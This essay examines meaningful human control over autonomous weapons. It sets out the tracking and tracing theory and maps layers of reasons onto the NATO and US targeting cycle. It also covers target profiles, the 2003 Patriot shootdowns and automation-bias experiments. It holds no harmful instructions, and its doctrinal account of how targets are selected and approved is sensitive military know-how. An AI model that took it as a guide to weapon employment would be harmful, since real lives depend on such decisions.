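# Commander's Intent, Rules of Engagement and Humanitarian Law as Layers of Reasons for Autonomous Weapons

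## Human control as responsiveness to reasons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued since the early 2010s about what control people must keep over such weapons. Much of the debate has been about "meaningful human control", the kind of control that keeps people in charge of, and answerable for, what a weapon does. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology later defined the phrase more precisely. In their theory, people control a machine only if its behaviour would change when the relevant human reasons changed. In war there are many such reasons, from an operator's wish to hit one vehicle to the law that protects the people standing beside it, and different people set them, some much further from the weapon than others.

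### The phrase and its origin

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law, made the case for meaningful human control in April 2013, in response to British policy. The government had promised parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire using its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and judged that this would be lawful if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles and satisfied the rules of engagement. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) demanded that the government say what its promise excluded. The organisation argued that setting a mission's parameters cannot by itself be sufficient control, because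 somebody always sets some parameters.

Its own proposal concerned individual attacks. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a given object has been proposed as a target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but on this view control stops being meaningful when a weapon conducts several attacks that each need their own timely consideration. In November 2013 the organisation asked diplomats, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), at what point control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful.

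The phrase spread faster than the proposal it came from, and by 2014 people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out that speakers could then mean control over the weapon, its critical functions or a single strike. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons, which meets under the same convention, now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the two expressions as alternatives and puts more weight on how states characterise the control than on the term. States still disagree about what the words commit them to. Turkey joined the consensus on the group's text but put on record, according to a United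 Nations transcript, that the text's references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the convention's review conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused the word "negotiate". Diplomacy has therefore not settled what the idea means, and the philosophical account has something to contribute.

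### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policy-makers and engineers had a principle but no theory, and so could not tell which regulations or designs followed from it. They started from the philosophy of free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) had argued that a person is morally responsible for an action when she has "guidance control" over it. This requires that the mechanism leading to the action, ordinarily her deliberation, be moderately responsive to reasons. Across a broad enough range of circumstances, it must enable her to recognise a strong reason to do otherwise and act on it. An agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot bring himself to do it, lacks this responsiveness. The mechanism must also be the person's own, which means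 she must have taken responsibility for it. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons perfectly well but does not meet this second condition, because the reasons are another person's.

Fischer and Ravizza's account does not require a will that is free from causation, which makes it easier to extend to machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, and apply both of the account's requirements to the whole system of people, software and hardware.

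Responsiveness becomes the *tracking* condition: the system's behaviour must vary with the relevant human reasons and with the facts that bear on them. The word comes from Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the facts, much as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature of the room. Suppose an officer relies on a system to find out whether children are present at a target. Two conditionals must hold:

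- If children were not present, the system would not indicate that they were.
- If children were present, the system would indicate that they were.

A system can give the right answer and still fail this test if it would have given the same answer had the facts been reversed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its answers looked good, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

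They ask the system to follow both the facts and the reasons of the people who deploy it, so that a change in those reasons changes what it does. If the figures at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the officer might have a reason to attack that she lacked before, and the system's behaviour should be able to change accordingly. A ceasefire shows the difference between the two demands more clearly. It removes the reason for striking without changing anything at the target, so a weapon with flawless sensors may still strike.

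A system can track reasons even if the machine understands nothing, because its behaviour only has to vary with those reasons. The "system" also includes operators, interfaces and procedures, so a supervisor who calls off an attack can supply responsiveness that the software lacks. The software can be probabilistic, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. They do not say where it should lie, which is a serious omission for anyone who has to test a weapon, since trials can sample only a few of the circumstances that the conditionals cover.

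Ownership becomes the *tracing* condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that same person responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know the machine's limits well but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine because they lack training. Nobody in this case satisfies the condition, even though nobody intends any misuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders of the time could satisfy it, citing the war crimes lawyer Dan Saxon on how much a general would have to assess before deployment, including the likely presence of civilians, the software's resistance to tampering and the operators'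 training.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons, but not necessarily its operator's. A weapon may therefore be under control without responding to its operator in all circumstances, provided that it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers. A weapon can also be under control while serving bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack, to gain an advantage. In their view, she satisfies tracing and the weapon satisfies tracking, and she is plainly culpable.

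That verdict sits awkwardly with their own definition. The condition speaks of the moral reasons *relevant* in the circumstances, and they concede that deciding which reasons are relevant is itself a normative matter. If the law of war is among them, the commander's weapon does not track them. The difficulty eases once one asks which reasons are in control: the weapon responds to the commander's and not to the law's. (The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp presses a related objection, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, summarise: the reasons must be ones that really count in favour of an act, whether or not they move anybody.)

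Among military writers, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object in *Meaningful Human Command* that meaningful human control presupposes machines with little autonomy and superiors who micromanage them. This objection has some force against requiring direct human involvement in each attack, but much less against tracking, which allows control from a distance and through intermediaries. Scholars still dispute, however, whether planning beforehand can replace a human decision close to the attack.

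### Near and distant reasons

If many people's reasons can count, a designer needs a way to order them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, proposed a "proximity scale", which orders reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. They drew it from the philosophy of action. Elizabeth Anscombe had distinguished the intention in an act, such as opening a door, from the further intention behind it, such as stealing, and from an intention for later that has not yet led to any action. Michael Bratman showed how intentions for the future belong to larger plans, which coordinate a person's conduct over time and with other people's. Alfred Mele called intentions for the present "proximal" and those for later "distal". Joseph Raz extended the range to rules and norms, which are also reasons for action and organise the nearer ones.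 Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also took from Donald Davidson the "accordion effect", the idea that one act has both narrow and wide explanations, all of them correct. For example, a pilot can release a bomb, destroy a bridge and delay a division with a single movement.

Distance on the scale combines time and complexity. Time matters through the order of the reasons rather than the absolute delay. A Mars rover that answers a steering command from Earth some fourteen minutes late is still responding to a proximal reason, and the same would hold for a munition that circles for an hour before carrying out an instruction to hit a particular radar. Distal reasons are also more complex, with simpler reasons as their components. People often hold distal reasons without any view about the components. For example, a bus passenger who wants to arrive by nine has no intentions about lanes or gears.

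Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that distal reasons affect behaviour only through more proximal ones. This is the most important part of their scheme for weapons. A government's wish to avoid a wider war restrains a missile only if somebody turns the wish into a rule, the rule into an order, and the order into a boundary in a mission file or an operator's refusal at a console. Something can be lost at each step.

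Users tend to hold proximal reasons, while governments express theirs through laws that constrain everyone nearer to the machine. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss a Tesla that crashed in 2016. It would have stopped if its driver had braked in time, but it was not designed to respond to his more general wish to arrive safely. They conclude that more automation can bring more meaningful control, provided that it makes the system more responsive to the relevant reasons. That condition is hard to meet with weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged in 2018 that robots at the time could not follow the reasoning that the law of war requires, and that a robot attacking without supervision in an unstructured environment would be outside meaningful human control.

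### The military ladder

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the scale for cars. They expect much of their discussion to apply to other intelligent machines but do not work out a military version, so the scale in this table is an extension of their idea. The examples are invented and the rates of change are rough.

| Layer | Who sets it | Example | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's decision | The person who activates or supervises the weapon | Strike this vehicle now | From minute to minute |
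| Commander's intent | The commander of the operation | Keep the enemy west of the river until Friday | With each operation, sometimes during it |
| Rules of engagement | A competent military or political authority | Do not fire across the border unless fired upon | With each campaign, with amendments at short notice |
| Political aims | The government | Restore the frontier without drawing in a neighbour | Over months, or overnight with a ceasefire |
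| Humanitarian law | States, through treaty and custom | Do not attack a soldier who has surrendered | Over decades |
| Moral reasons behind the law | No single authority | People who pose no threat should not be killed | Slowly, and amid dispute |

The comparison with a driver is imperfect. A driver sets several rungs herself, since the same person wants to turn left and to get home, but in an armed force the upper rungs reach the operator as orders from people she may never meet. The order of the rungs is also partly conventional. Rules of engagement convey both political aims and law to units, and in some forces they may belong on a lower rung than the commander's plan. The last column matters for any weapon that flies for hours, because the reasons people gave it at launch stay in force unless someone can send it new ones.

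The operator's decision, the commander's intent and the political aims mostly set goals, while rules of engagement, humanitarian law and the morality behind it mostly limit how those goals may be pursued. Baum and colleagues similarly distinguish the purposes of a delegation to a civilian AI agent from the boundaries on what the agent may do in pursuing them. In practice, a single layer can set both goals and limits. Hepworth and colleagues observe that a statement of commander's intent often includes constraints. A political aim can also act as a limit, as when a government wants to keep a neighbour out of the war.

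This still matters because the scale treats goals and limits alike, although they behave differently. A goal can be broken down into parts. For example, holding a river requires watching certain crossings, which requires placing certain sensors. The ban on attacking someone who has surrendered can't be broken down this way. It just applies in some situations and not others, so complexity is a poor measure of how distant it is.

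A more serious difference appears when reasons conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple rule in which a machine responds to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. This is sensible when the distal reason is a limit, as when the law overrides an operator's order to fire, but it can be alarming when the distal reason is a goal. Suppose the commander's plan calls for destroying a column and the operator decides to hold fire. Taken literally, the rule would have the weapon attack anyway. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule only as an illustration and say that other policies are possible. A military version would at least need to let a distal limit stop an attack without letting a distal goal start one that a person nearer the weapon has refused.

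Limits are also harder to check. If a weapon has never encountered a surrendering soldier, its record cannot show whether it would spare one. Only a counterfactual test, which examines what the weapon would do if a soldier surrendered, can show that.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

The Group of Governmental Experts, in its *Rolling Text* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon that meets this description still qualifies if a human sets the parameters of the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the characterisation in the group's later draft report as essential and has urged states not to narrow it (ICRC, 2026).

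A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide whether to attack. Other military software is further removed from that decision. It merges sensor feeds into a common picture without recommending anything, although Hepworth and colleagues point out that it also influences what commanders decide.

For tracking, an autonomous weapon differs from decision support in how late people can introduce new reasons. Once people have activated an autonomous weapon, it can respond only to what they have already put into its target profile, its software, and the area and time of its operation, unless they keep a link through which they can redirect or stop it. With decision support, a person decides whether to act on the system's proposal, and she can consider reasons from any layer, including a rule that changed an hour ago.

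Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that human presence is enough for control. They borrow from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre the example of someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. A targeting system used this way is still decision support, since a human approves every strike, but its strikes depend almost entirely on the software's ranking. A ship's anti-missile gun that picks its own targets may be more responsive to human reasons if its crew switches it on only in open water with no friendly aircraft nearby. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this kind of control, in which people arrange the surroundings so that the machine seldom meets a case it cannot handle.

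## The targeting cycle and the points where human reasons enter it

Reasons reach a weapon through the targeting cycle, a planning routine that armed forces use to set objectives, to find, approve and attack targets, and to assess the results. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the US armed forces' joint publication *JP 3-60* (2018) both divide the cycle into six phases with nearly identical names. US targeting staff still learn the same six phases, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026). In practice, staff often work on several phases at once.

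The table follows NATO's phases. Its last column is an interpretation, which matches each product to the layers of reasons it mainly carries.

| Phase | Who decides | Product | Reasons it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent, objectives and guidance | Member governments, then the task force commander | Targeting annex to the operation plan | Political aims, commander's intent, rules of engagement |
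| 2. Target development | A validation board under the commander or a delegate | Target folders, target list, restricted list, no-strike list | Commander's intent, humanitarian law, rules of engagement, policy |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists recommend, and nobody approves a strike yet | Measured aim point, choice of weapon, estimate of civilian harm | Humanitarian law, the effect the commander wants |
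| 4. Decision and assignment | The task force commander, or a higher authority for sensitive targets | Approved and prioritised target list | Commander's intent, political limits |
| 5. Planning and execution | Component commanders, unit planners, crews | Tasking order, mission data | The operator's decision, within limits set earlier |
| 6. Assessment | Staff advise, and the commander decides what to do next | Damage assessment, advice on striking again | Commander's intent |

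### From objectives to an approved target

In NATO the cycle starts with the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit. The council sets an operation's objectives and limits and approves "target sets", which are broad categories such as air defences, electric power or military leadership. The alliance's supreme commander in Europe turns this into military direction for the commander of a joint task force, who runs the operation. An annex to the operation plan then records who may approve an attack, how staff must identify a target and which method they must use to forecast civilian harm. Nobody needs to know about any particular building at this stage, but the council's choices already limit commanders, who may not attack a category it has left out without going back for approval. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on doctrine, targeting courses and conversations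 with more than fifty military practitioners, and reported that the political guidance is often broad and vague.

Target development makes the categories specific. Analysts study how the parts of an enemy system depend on one another, so they can say which radar or fuel depot matters and why. They open an electronic folder for each candidate target, which in American practice holds legal and planning information as well as intelligence. Other staff may then check whether the intelligence is right and the place serves the function recorded in the folder. *JP 3-60* makes this check optional and reserves it for targets with a high risk of error, because intelligence agencies could not check every target.

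The validation board comes next, and it considers almost every layer of reasons. According to Ekelhof, its members ask whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if they left it alone. A target that passes goes on the joint target list. If the commander wants conditions on how or when to attack it, it goes on a restricted list, and the entry must state the restriction, how long it lasts and who may lift it.

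The no-strike list covers places that law or policy protects, such as hospitals, embassies and religious sites. The reason for an entry matters when someone wants to remove it, because a government can waive its own policy but not humanitarian law. Allies don't always agree on the law, so they could read the same entry differently. Under NATO's text, a hospital that houses an enemy command post keeps its protected status as long as it still treats patients. The United States entered a reservation, holding that military use removes the protection even if the building keeps its original function.

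In the third phase, specialists match weapons to targets. They measure the aim point in three dimensions, work out which weapon would produce the desired damage, and estimate the harm to civilians. Political reasons can enter here too. *JP 3-60* gives the example of a weapon that would work against a target in a country where the force has no authority to use lethal means. Planners mark that pairing as unfeasible.

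The task force commander then approves a list of targets, usually at a coordination board attended by legal and political advisers and representatives of the air, land, sea and special forces. The approved list is a formal order to attack. Some targets need higher approval, from the supreme commander or the council in NATO and from the Secretary of Defense or the President in the United States. Each NATO government can also refuse to let its own forces take part in a strike.

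By this point the reasons in the target's folder have been reduced to a line on a list, and the crew will soon receive a set of coordinates, which give the result of the reasoning but not the reasoning itself. *JP 3-60*, the American doctrine on targeting, notes that unit planners do much better work when they receive the reasoning behind their task as well as the task. A weapon that follows coordinates will go to the same place regardless of what has happened to the building since the board met.

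### The six steps of execution

Once a unit has its orders, it carries them out in six steps that both doctrines call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO adds a seventh, "exploit", before "assess", for opportunities that a strike creates.

In the find step, intelligence staff and sensor operators search for objects that match the commander's priorities. They may have only a radar return or a shape on a screen, and they have to decide whether it deserves a closer look. If it turns out not to be a target, they discard it or add it to the no-strike list.

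*Fix.* They point more sensors at the object to establish what it is, exactly where it is and how long it will stay exposed. The result is positive identification, which NATO describes as "reasonable certainty" that something is a valid military objective. At this stage, humanitarian law gives the people at the sensors a standard of evidence to meet.

*Track.* Somebody keeps watching the target. NATO says the watchers should record, among other things, the movements of nearby civilians. If they lose the target, they have to fix it again.

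*Target.* Operations staff check the object against the commander's guidance, the law, the rules of engagement and the lists, choose a weapon and estimate civilian harm. Whoever holds "target engagement authority", the power to approve an attack, then decides whether to go ahead. This person may be the task force commander or someone several levels down, depending on the type of target and the expected damage around it.

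*Engage.* Headquarters sends the order, and the crew or operator carries it out. Under American doctrine, people keep checking the target's identification during the attack in case something changes.

*Assess.* Staff make a first estimate of whether the weapon hit and what it damaged.

The cycle's sixth phase continues this assessment over days or months to determine whether the damage had the effect the commander wanted. It also covers harm to civilians, and NATO calls for a mechanism to track casualties. Ekelhof warns that such harm can be hard to see from the air and may require an investigation on the ground. The commander may therefore learn quickly that a bomb hit its coordinates, but much later, or never, that it killed people it should not have.

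### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Staff use *deliberate* targeting when they have time to take a target through the whole cycle and put it in a plan. They use *dynamic* targeting when they find or select a target too late for that, usually within the current 24-hour period. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. The difference is how much time staff have, so they can plan a strike on a parked missile launcher a day ahead, or use dynamic targeting for a building that becomes urgent that afternoon.

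For a planned target, the six steps of execution mostly confirm what people decided earlier, though they can still lead to a change or cancellation. For an unexpected target, staff have to identify it, validate it and estimate civilian harm while the operation is under way, and they may have only minutes if the target is fleeting. *JP 3-60* calls for the same rigour in both cases but accepts that staff will know less about an unexpected target. It also allows the steps to run in parallel, and a single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may be able to complete all six.

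Commanders recover some of the lost time by deciding in advance. For the most urgent category, time-sensitive targets, NATO uses a matrix that the council has already approved. In the sample matrix, the row for a loaded ballistic missile launcher lists the launcher's priority, the desired effect (destruction), the officer who may approve the attack (the task force commander), the number of the applicable rule of engagement, the authorised level of collateral damage and the staff who must contribute to the identification. It also includes a remark that if the launcher is in range of NATO forces or key infrastructure, any available asset should engage it immediately.

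Somebody thought about each of those cells, which together cover most of the layers, but they were thinking about launchers in general. The people on duty still have to determine whether this vehicle is a launcher and who is standing next to it. *JP 3-60* adds that commanders should explain their intent and risk tolerance well enough for someone at the scene to act without a long consultation.

### Ekelhof's pilot

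Much of the argument about human control concentrates on the person who releases the weapon. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Ekelhof examined how much that person decides. Ekelhof used a routine kind of mission, reconstructed mostly from interviews. A crewed F-16 flies at night, through cloud and heavy rain, to drop GPS-guided bombs on a military compound that headquarters has already vetted and approved.

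Before take-off the pilot receives a target package with six items:

1. a description of the compound
2. its coordinates
3. an estimate of collateral damage, which is low provided that the crew follows the prescribed precautions
4. a recommendation on the type and number of weapons
5. the exact point where the bombs should hit
6. the weather forecast

Most of this list covers how the pilot should carry out the strike. The description and the damage estimate give some indication of why the strike might be lawful, but the list leaves out the legal reasoning and the compound's place in the commander's plan.

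The mission then goes through the six steps. To *find* the target, the pilot flies towards coordinates programmed in advance until the target is within the bombs' range. To *fix* it, a pilot would ordinarily confirm its identity, but this one can't see through the cloud and relies on the aircraft, the bombs' guidance and the checks made at headquarters. *Tracking* a compound takes no effort, since it doesn't move. In the *target* step, the pilot only has to load the coordinates and the angle, course and speed of impact, because intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander have already dealt with law and collateral damage. Because the risk to civilians is so low, the pilot may often release the bombs without asking for permission in flight.

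In the *engage* step, the aircraft's computer suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot only has to press the release switch, which aircrew call "pickling". The bombs then steer themselves by satellite. In the *assess* step, the pilot can report little more than that the bombs hit, and others have to find out what effect they had. Throughout the mission, the pilot neither gathers intelligence about the target nor analyses the law.

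This pilot still has a real power to withhold the bombs, but hardly any information on which to base a refusal. Article 36 denies that pressing a button on a computer's indication is enough for human control. Ekelhof counters that the pilot expects a particular weapon to have a particular effect on a known target. But Ekelhof concludes that an observer should ask whether the military organisation as a whole has control over its critical decisions, rather than whether the pilot does, because control in such a mission is distributed among the people who set objectives, developed the target and approved it.

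The tracking condition supports much of this. If displaced families had moved into the compound after the board approved it, nothing in the cockpit would have changed. The strike would have stopped only if somebody still watching the compound had told headquarters and headquarters had reached the pilot in time. The same would be true of an uncrewed aircraft that released its bombs at the computed moment. So a human at the trigger may contribute very few of the reasons for a strike, and replacing that human may remove less control than it seems to. But the earlier decisions may no longer have been sound when the bombs fell.

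The case has limits, some of which Ekelhof points out. The compound is fixed, vetted and a low risk to civilians, so nearly all the difficult judgements could come early. When the target is a truck that appeared ten minutes ago, those judgements come during execution, and Ekelhof accepts that the pilot's role in keeping the strike lawful may then be very different. The pilot may also know less. The ICRC post describes dynamic missions in which crews receive only the information they need for an effective attack and sometimes are not told what type of target it is. Whoever approves the strike by radio then holds most of the reasons for it.

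A more basic difference from autonomous weapons is that people chose that compound, and the bomb only had to reach it. For an autonomous weapon, a board can validate only the area of attack and a description of the permitted targets, so nobody can have checked the individual truck before the weapon attacks it. Some weapons also work outside the cycle. NATO's procedures do not apply to close combat or limit self-defence, and Ekelhof leaves out defensive systems such as the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile battery for the same reason. For these weapons, the reasons come from standing orders and from whoever switches them on.

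### Where software adds speed and volume

Most of the work in the targeting cycle happens long before anyone handles a weapon. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of it. Analysing an enemy system can take many months, and a force that enters a war with few prepared targets may use them up within days or weeks and then spend its time reacting to events. This explains why artificial intelligence seems to have entered targeting first through the intelligence branches, which had more data than their analysts could read in the time available.

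American forces already had simpler software, with one program to calculate the effects of weapons and another to estimate collateral damage. NATO was less well equipped. According to its 2021 doctrine, it lacks some of the automated tools for the last stage of target development and relies on member states to measure coordinates, match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm.

The US military has not so far changed the targeting cycle it teaches in response to faster analysis. No lesson title or objective in the Joint Targeting School's syllabus of August 2026 mentions artificial intelligence. In the longest exercise, students spend seven hours preparing and presenting a briefing for a coordination board. A syllabus is weak evidence of what happens in a wartime headquarters. But if the boards don't change, software that speeds up target development will send more work to the same few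 people.

In a hypothetical example, a board that spends ten minutes on each target can consider 48 in an eight-hour day. If software raises the number of candidates to 480, the board must cut its time to one minute each, let a backlog grow, or hand most of the decisions to lower-ranking officers. One minute is enough to confirm that a target's folder is complete, but probably not to consider what would happen if the force left the target alone. A longer list also makes it easier to fall into what the U.S. Air Force calls "target servicing", in which staff simply match available weapons to available targets and lose touch with the commander's objectives.

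Ekelhof expected that the technology could also increase human control by helping people better understand the area where they operate. That depends largely on whether commanders use the hours they save to check targets or to add more.

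## The operator's decision

The operator is closest to the weapon and has the simplest reasons, such as wanting to hit a particular vehicle now. Even this intention combines choices about what to attack, where, when and with which weapon, and whether to attack at all. A machine can make some of these choices and leave the rest to her, so "the operator decided" can describe very different arrangements.

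### Approving, supervising and launching

Air defence crews have worked with several of these arrangements for decades. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis. Both systems track incoming aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors towards them, and both offer a choice of modes. The operator can identify each radar track manually. She can let the computer identify and rank the threats, then order each engagement herself. Or she can let the computer fire at anything that meets set parameters, in which case she can only halt an engagement.

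Other weapons search for targets after launch. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, lists Harpy-class loitering munitions among the fielded weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. These munitions circle over an area until they detect a target. The table shows in simplified form what each arrangement leaves to the operator.

| Part of the decision | Approves each target | Supervises with a veto | Launches at a class of targets |
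|---|---|---|---|
| This object | Picks it, or accepts the software's pick | Accepts the software's pick by not stopping it | Describes a kind of object |
| This place | Sees where the target is | Sees it if there is time to look | Sets a search area |
| This moment | Gives the order to fire | Can only interrupt | Sets a start and an end |
| This weapon | Chooses or confirms it | Settles it when switching the mode on | Chooses it before launch |
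| No attack | Happens unless she acts | Happens only if she acts in time | Happens if nothing fits the description, or if she can still recall the weapon |

The last row matters most. When an operator is distracted, a strike goes ahead if she only has a veto, but not if she has to approve each target. To veto a strike, she has to notice the problem, feel sure enough to act and reach the control before the missile arrives.

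Deciding early gives the operator time to think. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prior control, before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, when people know more but may have no time to deliberate. It recommends making as many decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. An operator who has no link to the weapon after launch can decide beforehand but cannot make those adjustments.

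### Target profiles

An operator who launches a weapon at a class of targets has to rely on a target profile, the set of sensor readings that will make the weapon attack. For example, she may intend to destroy an enemy radar, while the weapon responds to radio emissions with a certain frequency and pulse pattern. The weapon is useful because those emissions usually come from an enemy radar.

What the operator wants and what the weapon does can differ when circumstances change. If the enemy crew switches the radar off, the operator still wants to destroy it, but the weapon no longer detects a target. If her own side captures the radar and turns it on, she wants the attack to stop, but the weapon attacks anyway. It would also attack a cheap transmitter that imitated the pattern, or the real radar after the enemy had parked it beside a clinic. If the crew surrendered and left the radar running,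 the weapon would still attack it and endanger them.

Van Diggelen and colleagues see no clear boundary between carrying out a decision and making one, so they place weapons on a spectrum. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it at a particular ship. A naval mine that explodes when it detects a certain acoustic signature works from a looser description of its target. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat leaves much more to its software. The researchers leave it to experts to judge whether a machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders. To help them judge, experts can list the counterfactual changes that would matter to the operator and check which of them the sensors would register.

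Designers can narrow a profile by adding conditions, but then the weapon will miss some real targets. Some of the operator's reasons also have no physical signature. For example, whether an aircraft is an enemy depends on its allegiance, which air forces try to infer with a system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). A ground station sends a coded query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. The right reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but one that doesn't reply may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed.

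### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot computer recognised anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered many types of missile available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began descending towards its base. Its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

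The battery's crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They queried the track, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The crew made this decision, but they added very little to what the profile had already supplied. If the object had been a missile, they would have seen the same symbol, received no reply and fired. They did not have the facts that could have changed their minds. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

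Later in the war, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Breaking Defense, this happened after the Army had introduced measures meant to put humans firmly in control. CSET reports that in some of the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents that year, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track.

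An Army general troubled by the operators' "absolute trust in automation" asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out what had caused it. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the problem to years before the war. Operational tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but this information never reached the crews' training or procedures. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its units came to value quick reactions and trust in the system. Training was largely rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic.

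Hawley warns against putting too much blame on the operators, who did much of what the Army had taught them to do. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command likewise found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot failure, specialists had already written a patch for a known fault, but did not hurry to install it because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without rebooting it. If the way the armed forces buy and develop software is the main cause, training operators better will solve only part of the problem.

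The crews also faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that war, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, so there was roughly one mistaken shootdown for every 20,000 flights. A system can therefore identify nearly every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in almost a fifth of its attacks, because real missiles are so rare. The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

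### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Accident reports cannot show how common it is, because investigators rarely examine approvals that turned out well.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn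 attribute the peak to the overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they show how much the advice influenced people rather than how often it misled them. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a visual guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent, including trials in which the advice was right. Among trials with wrong advice, the rates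 were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

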